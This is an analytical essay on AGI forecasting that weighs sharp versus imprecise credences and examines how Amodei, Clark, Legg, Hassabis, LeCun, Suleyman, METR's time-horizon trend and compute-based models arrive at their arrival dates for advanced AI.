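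The philosopher James Joyce is one of the best-known defenders of imprecise credences, a position that Carr (2020) contrasts with the traditional theory of sharp numbers. On this view, a rational person's opinion is a set of probability functions. These might assign AGI by 2030 anything from 25% to 70%, and the person's definite opinions are only those on which all the functions agree. Joyce thinks that when the evidence is as unspecific as it is for AGI, choosing one number from the set means pretending to know something that the evidence doesn't supply. A choice between two bets illustrates the difference. Someone who is exactly 50% confident of AGI by 2030 should be indifferent between $100 if it arrives and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If the first prize rises by a dollar, she should clearly prefer it, but most people would still be undecided.

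Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, replies with another pair of bets. The first loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2030 and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so it would be foolish to decline both. Someone with a sharp credence never would, because the first bet is attractive at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%. But someone whose credence runs from 25% to 70% might decline both if they were offered one after the other. She may decline the first because it looks bad at 70%, and the second because it looks bad at 25%. She would break no rule by doing so, yet she would give up a certain $5. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have perfectly sharp credences.

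Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that someone with imprecise credences can make sensible sequences of choices. The natural way to do so is to plan: she knows that both bets are coming, sees that refusing both is the worst plan, and sticks to a better one. But it is unclear what holds her to the plan once she has declined the first bet. She can no longer get the guaranteed $5 from taking both, and the remaining bet is favorable on some of the probabilities she allows and unfavorable on others. She will do fine if she keeps to her plan, but whether rationality alone requires her to do so is still in dispute.

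Elga and Joyce would interpret a bare "50%" differently. If Elga is right, it may be a complete statement of how confident the speaker is, and the AGI forecaster differs from the coin tosser in how easily she would change her mind. The coin tosser will stay at 50% until the coin lands, while the forecaster might expect to be anywhere between 30% and 70% a year from now, with those possibilities averaging out to 50% under the averaging rule. If Joyce is right, the single number usually misstates the forecaster's confidence, and she should have given a range. She could add a sentence giving that range, or saying how much she expects her estimate to move.

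Company leaders sometimes say how firmly they hold a number. Amodei called his ten-year figure "a strong view" and his 50/50 figure a hunch. Clark wrote "60%+" at the top of his essay and "~60%" near the end, and said he would give 30% for 2027 if pushed. These figures look more like picks from a range than exact estimates.

How much this matters depends on the decision. In the computing example, the purchase needed 75% confidence that it would pay off. A buyer whose credence ranged from 30% to 70% should hold back on either theory, because the whole range is below the threshold. If the range were 40% to 80%, a buyer who believed in imprecise credences could defensibly buy or not buy, while Elga would insist that the buyer has a single credence within that range and should work out whether it is above or below 75%.

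## How company leaders reach their numbers

Amodei and Clark have both explained at some length how they arrived at their figures, though they may have picked them from a range. Amodei starts close to certainty and subtracts a few percentage points for each thing that might go wrong. This is a simple form of decomposition, splitting a hard question into parts that are easier to judge. Clark forms an overall impression from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, though he admits they all have flaws. Leaders at other companies have mostly given shorter explanations, and some argue about what AI still lacks without giving a number.

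### Amodei's two deductions

Amodei's confidence goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in February 2026, the idea is that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic inputs. The main ones are computing power, the amount of data, its quality and variety, the length of training, and a training goal that still works at enormous scale. (The other two on his list of seven concern numerical stability, which keeps a large training run from breaking down.)

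Predicting the next word was one such goal. AI companies now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Amodei said results from reinforcement learning improve in the same way. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score on mathematics contests, and Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of other tasks.

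He also expects more varied training to give models broader abilities, as it did before. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow collection of fiction, was poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by working out roughly how price depended on size. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, as companies move from training on mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

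When he first saw these trends in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that they would lead to something like human intelligence. By February 2026 he put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He took off about 5% for shocks, such as a war over Taiwan, that could delay everything by a decade. The other 5% was for doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He had no such doubt about programming, where running the code shows whether it works, and he expected AI to do it from start to finish within one or two years.

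The arithmetic is right, since 95% of 95% is about 90%, but the list of things that could go wrong is too short. It leaves out a deliberate slowdown and the possibility that scaling itself stalls. His own account of the returns suggests how scaling could stall. If every equal gain takes ten times as much training, the trend lasts only as long as companies can keep multiplying what they spend. Deducting another 5% for each omission would lower his estimate to about 81%. This is a common weakness of decomposition, because people assign probabilities only to the failures they think of and so treat the others as impossible.

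Amodei also seems to lower his probability only slightly to account for tasks that are hard to check. Patel asked why he treated these tasks separately if models generalize. Amodei replied that he was almost sure because Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from tasks it could check to tasks it couldn't. That may well be true, but it is hard to demonstrate because nobody can easily score a model on these tasks. They also include original science, which matters a great deal because the system is supposed to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners.

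Later in the interview, Amodei gave "99%, 95%" for the same ten years. Dropping one of his two deductions would give 95%, but 99% leaves almost no room even for the shocks, and he had just said that this kind of uncertainty made it hard to go much above 90%. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred. Patel was now asking a slightly different question, which was when AI could replace a video editor with six months' experience of the job. That is easier than doing everything the geniuses could do, but Amodei answered that "all this" would happen within ten years. Most likely he meant "almost certainly" each time and didn't recalculate.

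### From ten years to three

Much less evidence supports the 50/50 figure for one to three years, and Amodei acknowledged this by calling it a hunch. Patel pointed out that someone could accept everything Amodei said about progress and still not expect a humanlike agent until 2035. To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs to know what level of capability AI must reach as well as how fast it is improving. Scaling laws, in their original form, relate computing power to how well a model predicts text. They don't specify how good its predictions must be before it can do a Nobel Prize winner's work. Amodei described models advancing from a smart high school student to a smart college student and then to PhD and professional work. That description is reasonable, but the steps have no unit, so nobody can use them to calculate how far PhD-level ability is from a country of geniuses.

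The short forecast also depends on whether AI needs to learn on the job. Patel said he still hired people for simple work with text because they improved over the months, while models did not. Amodei first answered that models might not need this ability, because they have vast knowledge from training and can also learn from what they read during a task. They can read a million tokens (pieces of words) this way, equivalent to days or weeks of human reading. He thought these two things "may just be enough" but didn't know for sure. He also saw a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two. Having two possible answers makes the forecast more plausible, but he offered no measurement for either.

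Patel's other objection came from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. As Patel paraphrased it, a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of special practice environments to learn Excel. Amodei agreed that this is a puzzle, because models need trillions of words and people don't. He suggested that training does part of what evolution did for the human brain, so comparing training with one person's education is unfair. If he is right, inefficient learning makes AI expensive to build but doesn't limit what it can do once built.

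Amodei has since added the premise that AI is speeding up its own development. In June, he still relied on scaling, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for only another year or two. By September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In February, he had estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. He had also told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, but in the video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026), he admitted that he hadn't appreciated how fast it would go.

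This feedback loop ought to shorten his February forecast, perhaps by a lot. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The more likely he thinks such limits are, the less the loop should shorten his forecast of what will actually happen. The 90% and the 50% predate both developments, so it would be a mistake to quote either as his view in December.

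### Clark's mosaic of benchmarks

Although Clark co-founded Anthropic, he based his 60% probability that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028 mostly on public information. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), he describes his method as assembling a mosaic. He concedes that any single benchmark may mislead and asks readers to look at the overall trend.

| What the test measures | Earlier result | Latest result Clark cites |
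| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Length of task, in skilled-human time, that AI completes half the time | About 30 seconds, 2022 | About 12 hours, 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | About 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Competing offline in machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
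| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Improving small models through further training (PostTrainBench) | None given | 25% to 28%, April 2026; human researchers 51% |

The fifth result is probably the most striking, because a human researcher needs four to eight hours to make that training code just four times as fast. The last result is closest to the event Clark is forecasting, and in it the best AI systems got about half the improvement that people did.

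Clark gets from these scores to his conclusion by arguing that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it, and repeat. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), come along only occasionally. The benchmarks cover much of the routine work, and with longer time horizons, AI can do more of it in sequence. AI systems can also manage other AI systems, so a team of them can divide up a large project. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but that nobody yet knows how much of AI research it can do.

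Clark gave only 30% for 2027 because of that uncertainty. He thinks research needs some creativity and unorthodox ideas, and in May he hadn't seen AI supply them in a major way. He cited a project in which mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 of the problems left by Paul Erdős. They thought only one of the 13 solutions it produced was interesting. He also mentioned Move 37, a surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match. Ten years later, nothing more impressive had replaced it as the standard example of machine creativity, which Clark took as a weak sign against his own forecast. Since he gave 2027 a low probability for this reason, a run of major discoveries by AI should raise his estimate more than another high score in coding.

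This argument is in some tension with Clark's claim that even relatively uncreative systems could probably push themselves forward, only more slowly. If so, creativity affects how good the successor is and how soon it comes, but an AI might train a slightly better version of itself without any. The two claims are consistent if a company would count only a successor about as good as the one its own researchers could have built. Clark's definition, a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself", doesn't specify how good the successor must be.

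The benchmarks in the table are weaker evidence for Clark's 60% than they appear. A computer can score all of them, and Clark warns that writing efficient code for AI chips is unusually suited to AI because the rewards are easy to check. The same warning applies to most of his list. Deciding which experiment deserves a month of a company's computing power is much harder to score. The benchmarks also measure parts of the job separately, while the event he is forecasting requires one system to do all of them, at full scale, without a person stepping in. He acknowledges the problem of scale by predicting that someone will demonstrate this with a smaller model first.

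The essay doesn't explain why the scores imply 60% rather than 40% or 80%. One way to check the figure is to split it into steps, as Amodei would. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI can handle the engineering by the end of 2028, a 70% chance that it can then also supply the ideas it needs, and a 90% chance that, if it can do both, nothing else stands in the way. Multiplying these gives about 60%. The benchmarks are good evidence for the first number, weak evidence for the second and almost none for the third. Someone who accepted every score in the table but gave the second step 35% would arrive at about 30%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second step, which the table barely measures.

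Anthropic's figures show that a large speed-up in one part of the work can produce a much smaller speed-up overall. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and adds that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". In February, Amodei estimated the overall speed-up at 15% to 20%. The figures come from different months, and more code isn't necessarily better code, but they can both be right because of Amdahl's law, which Amodei and Clark both mention. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *s* = 8 and *p* = 0.19, the overall speed-up is 20%. Even infinitely fast coding would increase that to only about 23%, because people would still be doing the other 81% of the work at the old speed. Clark's forecast requires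 AI to take over the remaining work too.

Clark also counts the industry's ambitions as evidence. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and the startup Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. Companies set such goals partly because they have seen the same benchmarks, so the goals shouldn't count as separate evidence. The money and effort behind them surely do make success more likely, though.

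### Legg's date since 2011

Legg's forecast long predates the benchmarks. He traces it to reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that algorithms able to use huge amounts of both would become more and more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Amodei made much the same bet in 2017. Growth in computing was a measurable trend, but the prediction that somebody would find the algorithms was a judgment, which now looks very good.

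On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that he was once again leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. He forecast a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, so its mode comes first, then its median, then its mean. If all three are measured as waiting times from the same starting point, the median is the cube root of the mean squared times the mode. From the end of 2011 to the middle of each forecast year, the mean is 16.5 years and the mode is 13.5. The median is the cube root of 16.5² × 13.5, or about 15.4 years, which falls near the middle of 2027.

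The same curve implies a 10% chance by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036. But in an interview earlier in 2011, Legg had given 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The two forecasts have about the same median, but their 90% dates are 14 years apart. Legg evidently had a firm view of roughly when AGI would come but was much less sure how wrong he might be, so the curve makes his forecast look more exact than it was.

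In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in November 2026 he gave 65% before 2028. Keeping the same date as years pass without AGI, which people often admire him for, means becoming more confident, because an uneventful wait should push the median later. If Legg had kept his 2011 curve and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, he should have given about 35% for the end of 2028 at the end of 2025, not 50%, and about 14% for the end of 2027 in late November 2026, not 65%. Either the evidence from those years raised his estimates a lot, or he had started forecasting an easier event.

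Probably both happened. In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Minimal AGI, as The Decoder reports it, is more definite and is a fair reading of "human-level". If Legg meant that all along, the event has stayed the same. But a reader in 2011 could easily have imagined a machine that could also do what the best humans do, which Legg now calls full AGI. On that reading, his date has slipped into the early 2030s. The "proto-AGI" he described in 2011 as an early milestone also had basic control of movement, while his present definition covers only cognitive tasks. Legg deserves credit for an unusually steady forecast, with the qualification that he made the event precise only when it was already close.

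### Hassabis and the missing abilities

Hassabis has usually justified later dates by pointing to what AI can't yet do. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he named three gaps: systems stop learning once their training ends, plan poorly over long periods, and perform inconsistently, winning medals in mathematics but failing at easy sums. His Einstein test for original thought exists in more than one version, and an AI might pass one version but fail another. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a version in which a system knows only what people knew by 1911 and has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

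A list of missing abilities is useful because it commits the forecaster to saying what would change his mind. To get a date from it, he also has to estimate how long each gap will take to close and decide whether closing it is necessary. Hassabis, for example, treats continual learning as a requirement for AGI, while Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses" may be possible without it.

Hassabis's timeline for AGI shortened quickly during 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures, including longer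 ones from the start of the year.

The April and October statements may be consistent. "Very likely within five years" gives a late date for arrival, while "two to three years" seems to be a middle estimate. If "very likely" meant 85% and the hazard rate were constant, the median in April would already have been less than two years away. The change from June to October is better evidence of a real revision. Three to five years from June 2026 is mid-2029 to mid-2031, and two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029, so the end of the range moved about twenty months earlier in four months.

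It is hard to tell whether this was sound updating or drift that he could have predicted. A sound forecaster moves his median closer when he sees evidence that AI is progressing faster than he expected, and there was plenty of it in those months if Amodei is right that progress sped up over the summer. Two or three moves in the same direction aren't very suspicious either. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

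Hassabis hasn't tied the new date to his own list. If he had said in October that systems could now learn continually, or that he had seen one produce an original idea, listeners could check his reasoning. 澎湃新闻 suggests that the revision is based partly on work at his drug company, Isomorphic Labs. It cites the company's claim that its system is more than twice as accurate as the earlier AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of how drugs bind to proteins. That would be a poor reason by his own standard, because he says a system that excels at one narrow task is not AGI. The phrase "nearer and nearer" is also slightly worrying. If he expects his estimate next spring to be one to two years, whatever happens in between, he should give that estimate now. If he is only describing how his estimates have changed so far, the phrase is fine.

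### LeCun and the wrong road

Yann LeCun also points to a missing ability, but he draws the stronger conclusion that large language models are a dead end. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to start AMI Labs. In July, he gave this conclusion as his reason for leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI is building "world models", which learn to predict what happens in the physical world, such as how an object will move or what an action will cause. LeCun argues that this is closer to how babies and animals learn, and far more efficient than training on text, according to 蕃新聞's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026).

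LeCun's argument is more about how human-level AI will be built than when. He thinks human intelligence rests on understanding how the world behaves, and that a system that mainly predicts words won't acquire that understanding however large it gets. On this view, continued scaling won't lead to human-level AI, and nobody can predict its arrival from the number of chips, because someone has to make a different method work first.

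LeCun's observation about efficiency is sound, and Amodei accepts it, but they disagree about whether it matters. A toddler's efficiency proves that a better way of learning exists, but it doesn't prove that language models can't reach the same abilities. They may just need more data and computing power. LeCun's case is strongest for physical skills, which are hard to learn from text and for which data is scarce. It is weaker for the event Amodei forecasts, because the geniuses in his data center have no bodies and work through computers. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true on time even if LeCun is right that language models will never understand a kitchen as a child does.

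"Dead end" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that language models will never themselves become human-level AI or that they won't help anyone build it. LeCun's argument supports the first claim, but only the second implies a long wait. If AI can do AI research by 2028, as Clark forecasts, it could also work on world models. Large companies are already exploring that route. 蕃新聞 mentions Google DeepMind's Genie project and OpenAI's work on video models that may learn physical dynamics.

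AMI's chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, prefers not to use the term AGI and says the company isn't chasing labels. 蕃新聞 quotes an unnamed researcher who jokes that to venture capitalists AGI means whatever gets their company a $10 billion valuation, but also suggests that Lebrun's stance may help present AMI as the company that puts science first. Dropping the term is reasonable given how loosely people use it, but skeptics who reject it rarely replace it with an event they would put a number on, so their forecasts are harder to test than Musk's.

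Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. Those remarks are about danger, so they shouldn't be read as a prediction that superintelligence will arrive late. A person could expect it next year and share LeCun's lack of concern.

### Suleyman's changing event

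In late 2025 Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* called Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, a "non-believer" because he had described the pursuit of superintelligence as absurd. But a person can consider the pursuit absurd and still expect it to succeed soon. In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done sitting at a computer within a year or 18 months, citing accounting, law, marketing and project management.

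By June, Suleyman seemed to have retreated, saying AI would automate routine tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). He sounded confident again on December 7, when he predicted that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, "likely in '27, but certainly by '28" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). This latest forecast is about as early as Musk's prediction of superhuman ability at anything digital, but it covers perhaps half as much digital work.

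Suleyman's three statements concern different events. His February forecast was about automation, his June remark was mainly about jobs, and his December forecast is about performance. An AI can beat people at a task without a company having automated that task, and a company can automate most of a worker's tasks without eliminating the job. Amodei drew the same distinctions for programmers in his February interview. He said AI might write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then do 90% of the whole job including testing and setup, then all of today's job, and only after that might demand for programmers fall by 90%. He complained that people had mistaken his prediction about the first step for a prediction about the last. Suleyman may therefore have changed his mind about the technology much less than the headlines suggest. Lichtenberg calls the new forecast "slightly roomier", which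 is right about the dates, since the window now closes at the end of 2028 instead of in August 2027.

Suleyman extrapolates from a trend, as Amodei does. He said that people who worked on AI between 2010 and 2020 lived in "the flat part of the exponential", when capability rose tenfold again and again with little effect on the world. Since 2020 it has improved by another three or four factors of ten, and he considers training runs with 1,000 times today's computation already "baked into the system". An exponential curve doesn't really have a flat part, since it grows by the same proportion everywhere. A better explanation is that the systems were improving all along but only recently became good enough to be useful. If each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same gain, as Amodei said of reinforcement learning, a further factor of 1,000 would bring three more such gains. That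 is a good reason to expect much better AI, but like Amodei's trend, it doesn't show at what point AI will overtake people on most tasks.

"Certainly by '28" is the hardest part of Suleyman's forecast to justify, because it leaves him almost no room to doubt current methods if 2027 passes without the event. Suppose "likely in '27" means 70% and "certainly" means 99%. If the event doesn't happen by the end of 2027, he should then be about 97% sure that it will happen in 2028, because 29 of the remaining 30 percentage points fall in that year. Clark's figures imply only 43% for his own event after an uneventful 2027, because he would take such a year as a sign that current methods might lack something.

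## Forecasts from trends and models

Unlike Suleyman and Amodei, anyone who builds an explicit model has to specify how far a trend must continue before AI overtakes people. The resulting date is only as reliable as the model's inputs, but other people can change an input and see how the date changes.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives AI models the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. A model may take well under an hour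 to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

Suppose an AI counts as a superhuman researcher once it can do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work for one person. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take 22 months, until autumn 2028. But in March 2025 METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months, using models released since 2019. At that rate they would take 43 months, until summer 2030.

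Nothing in METR's data singles out 2,000 hours, and other lengths give very different dates.

| Task length that counts as superhuman research | Doublings from 27 hours | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 2.6 | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2030 |
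| 10,000 hours (five years) | 8.5 | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 200,000 hours (100 people for a year) | 12.9 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

All of these lengths are defensible. An AI that reliably did four-week projects might combine them into a research program, as people do. But a program that changes the field may take a hundred people a full year, and the hard part may be coordinating their work.

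Forecast dates also depend on how many hours count as a week, month or year. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and applies the seven-month doubling trend. It dates week-long tasks to 2028, month-long tasks to 2029 and year-long tasks to 2031. Those dates fit calendar time, with a 168-hour week. With 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years, the same trend gives 2027, 2028 and 2030.

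### How solid the trend is

The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks METR includes. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

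Estimates of a single model's horizon are therefore very uncertain. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this much too low. METR's November figure, from a harder set of tasks, is close to her January prediction.

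An error in the level of the horizon has little effect on a forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time matters far more, and it moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

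Doublings may not all be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This helps explain why horizons grew so fast around 2024, when the best models' horizons were in the easier range. It can't explain the growth from about one hour to 27 hours since early 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

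Forecasters who accept the measurements still have to decide what they imply. *METR Time Horizons*, written when the doubling time was about 3.5 months, says at least one of three things must be true: AI will reach the top of the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The post notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. That makes it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of METR's tasks, though both measures rely heavily on work that a computer can score.

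METR's new tests include some work that a computer can't score. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would trail the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections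 did. A widening gap is harder to correct for, and if the widening continues, the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't describe real research and every date in the table is too early.

### Biological anchors

The best-known earlier model was based on computation rather than task lengths. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her central estimate was that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ while a person grows up. She estimated that evolution took perhaps 10⁴¹ operations to produce brains. She also estimated the computation needed to train neural networks, based on the size of the brain or the genome, and most of these estimates fell between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹.

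Cotra then weighted each estimate and projected chip prices, the efficiency of algorithms, and how much somebody would be willing to spend on one training run. She treated the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that somebody could afford enough computation by then. Her first median forecast was about 2050.

Cotra's estimates of the computation required differed by seventeen powers of ten between the one based on a human childhood and the one based on evolution, so the result depended largely on the weights she chose by judgment. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the think tank RAND, found in early 2026 that central estimates from models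 of this kind fell in the 2030s, and that nobody independent had properly validated the influential models.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model is also based on computation, but it counts "effective compute", which combines additional chips with better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, defines growth in effective compute as the increase in computation developers would have needed to match a newer AI using the algorithms they had when they built an older one. If a company doubles the computation it uses and finds algorithms that need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold.

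At first the project used METR's time horizons to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so the date depended on the horizon each forecaster required. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed about 1.6 doublings. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, so those doublings would have taken a little over six months. These changes, along with some new data, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement accounts for roughly a third of that shift.

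By August the team had lost confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and even whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes engineers three times as fast today, it would make them five times as fast after one doubling and nine times as fast after two. Uplift is closer than a benchmark to the event being forecast, but a forecaster still has to guess how much uplift an AI that did all the coding would provide.

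### Anthropic's pace

In November the team revised its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since.

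The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but this understates the uncertainty. When METR varied its assumptions, for example about how hard the test questions are, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

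METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure against a published chart, but they can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

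Lifland and colleagues conclude from these numbers that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that gain is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the true speed-up is METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, and 2.5 if it is 2.9. If the speed-up is 1.9 but AI accounts for only half of the gain, the result is about 1.5.

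An overall speed-up of 1.7 means the researchers' own work must have sped up by far more than that, because Anthropic's computing power did not grow 1.7 times as fast.

### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues used the new evidence in several simple extrapolations and in their full model. Each method gives an arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers.

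| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, until AI's judgment matches that of top researchers | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
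| Uplift per index point | The growing speed-up from each point gained on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop that leads to superintelligence in about a year | Sometime in 2027 |
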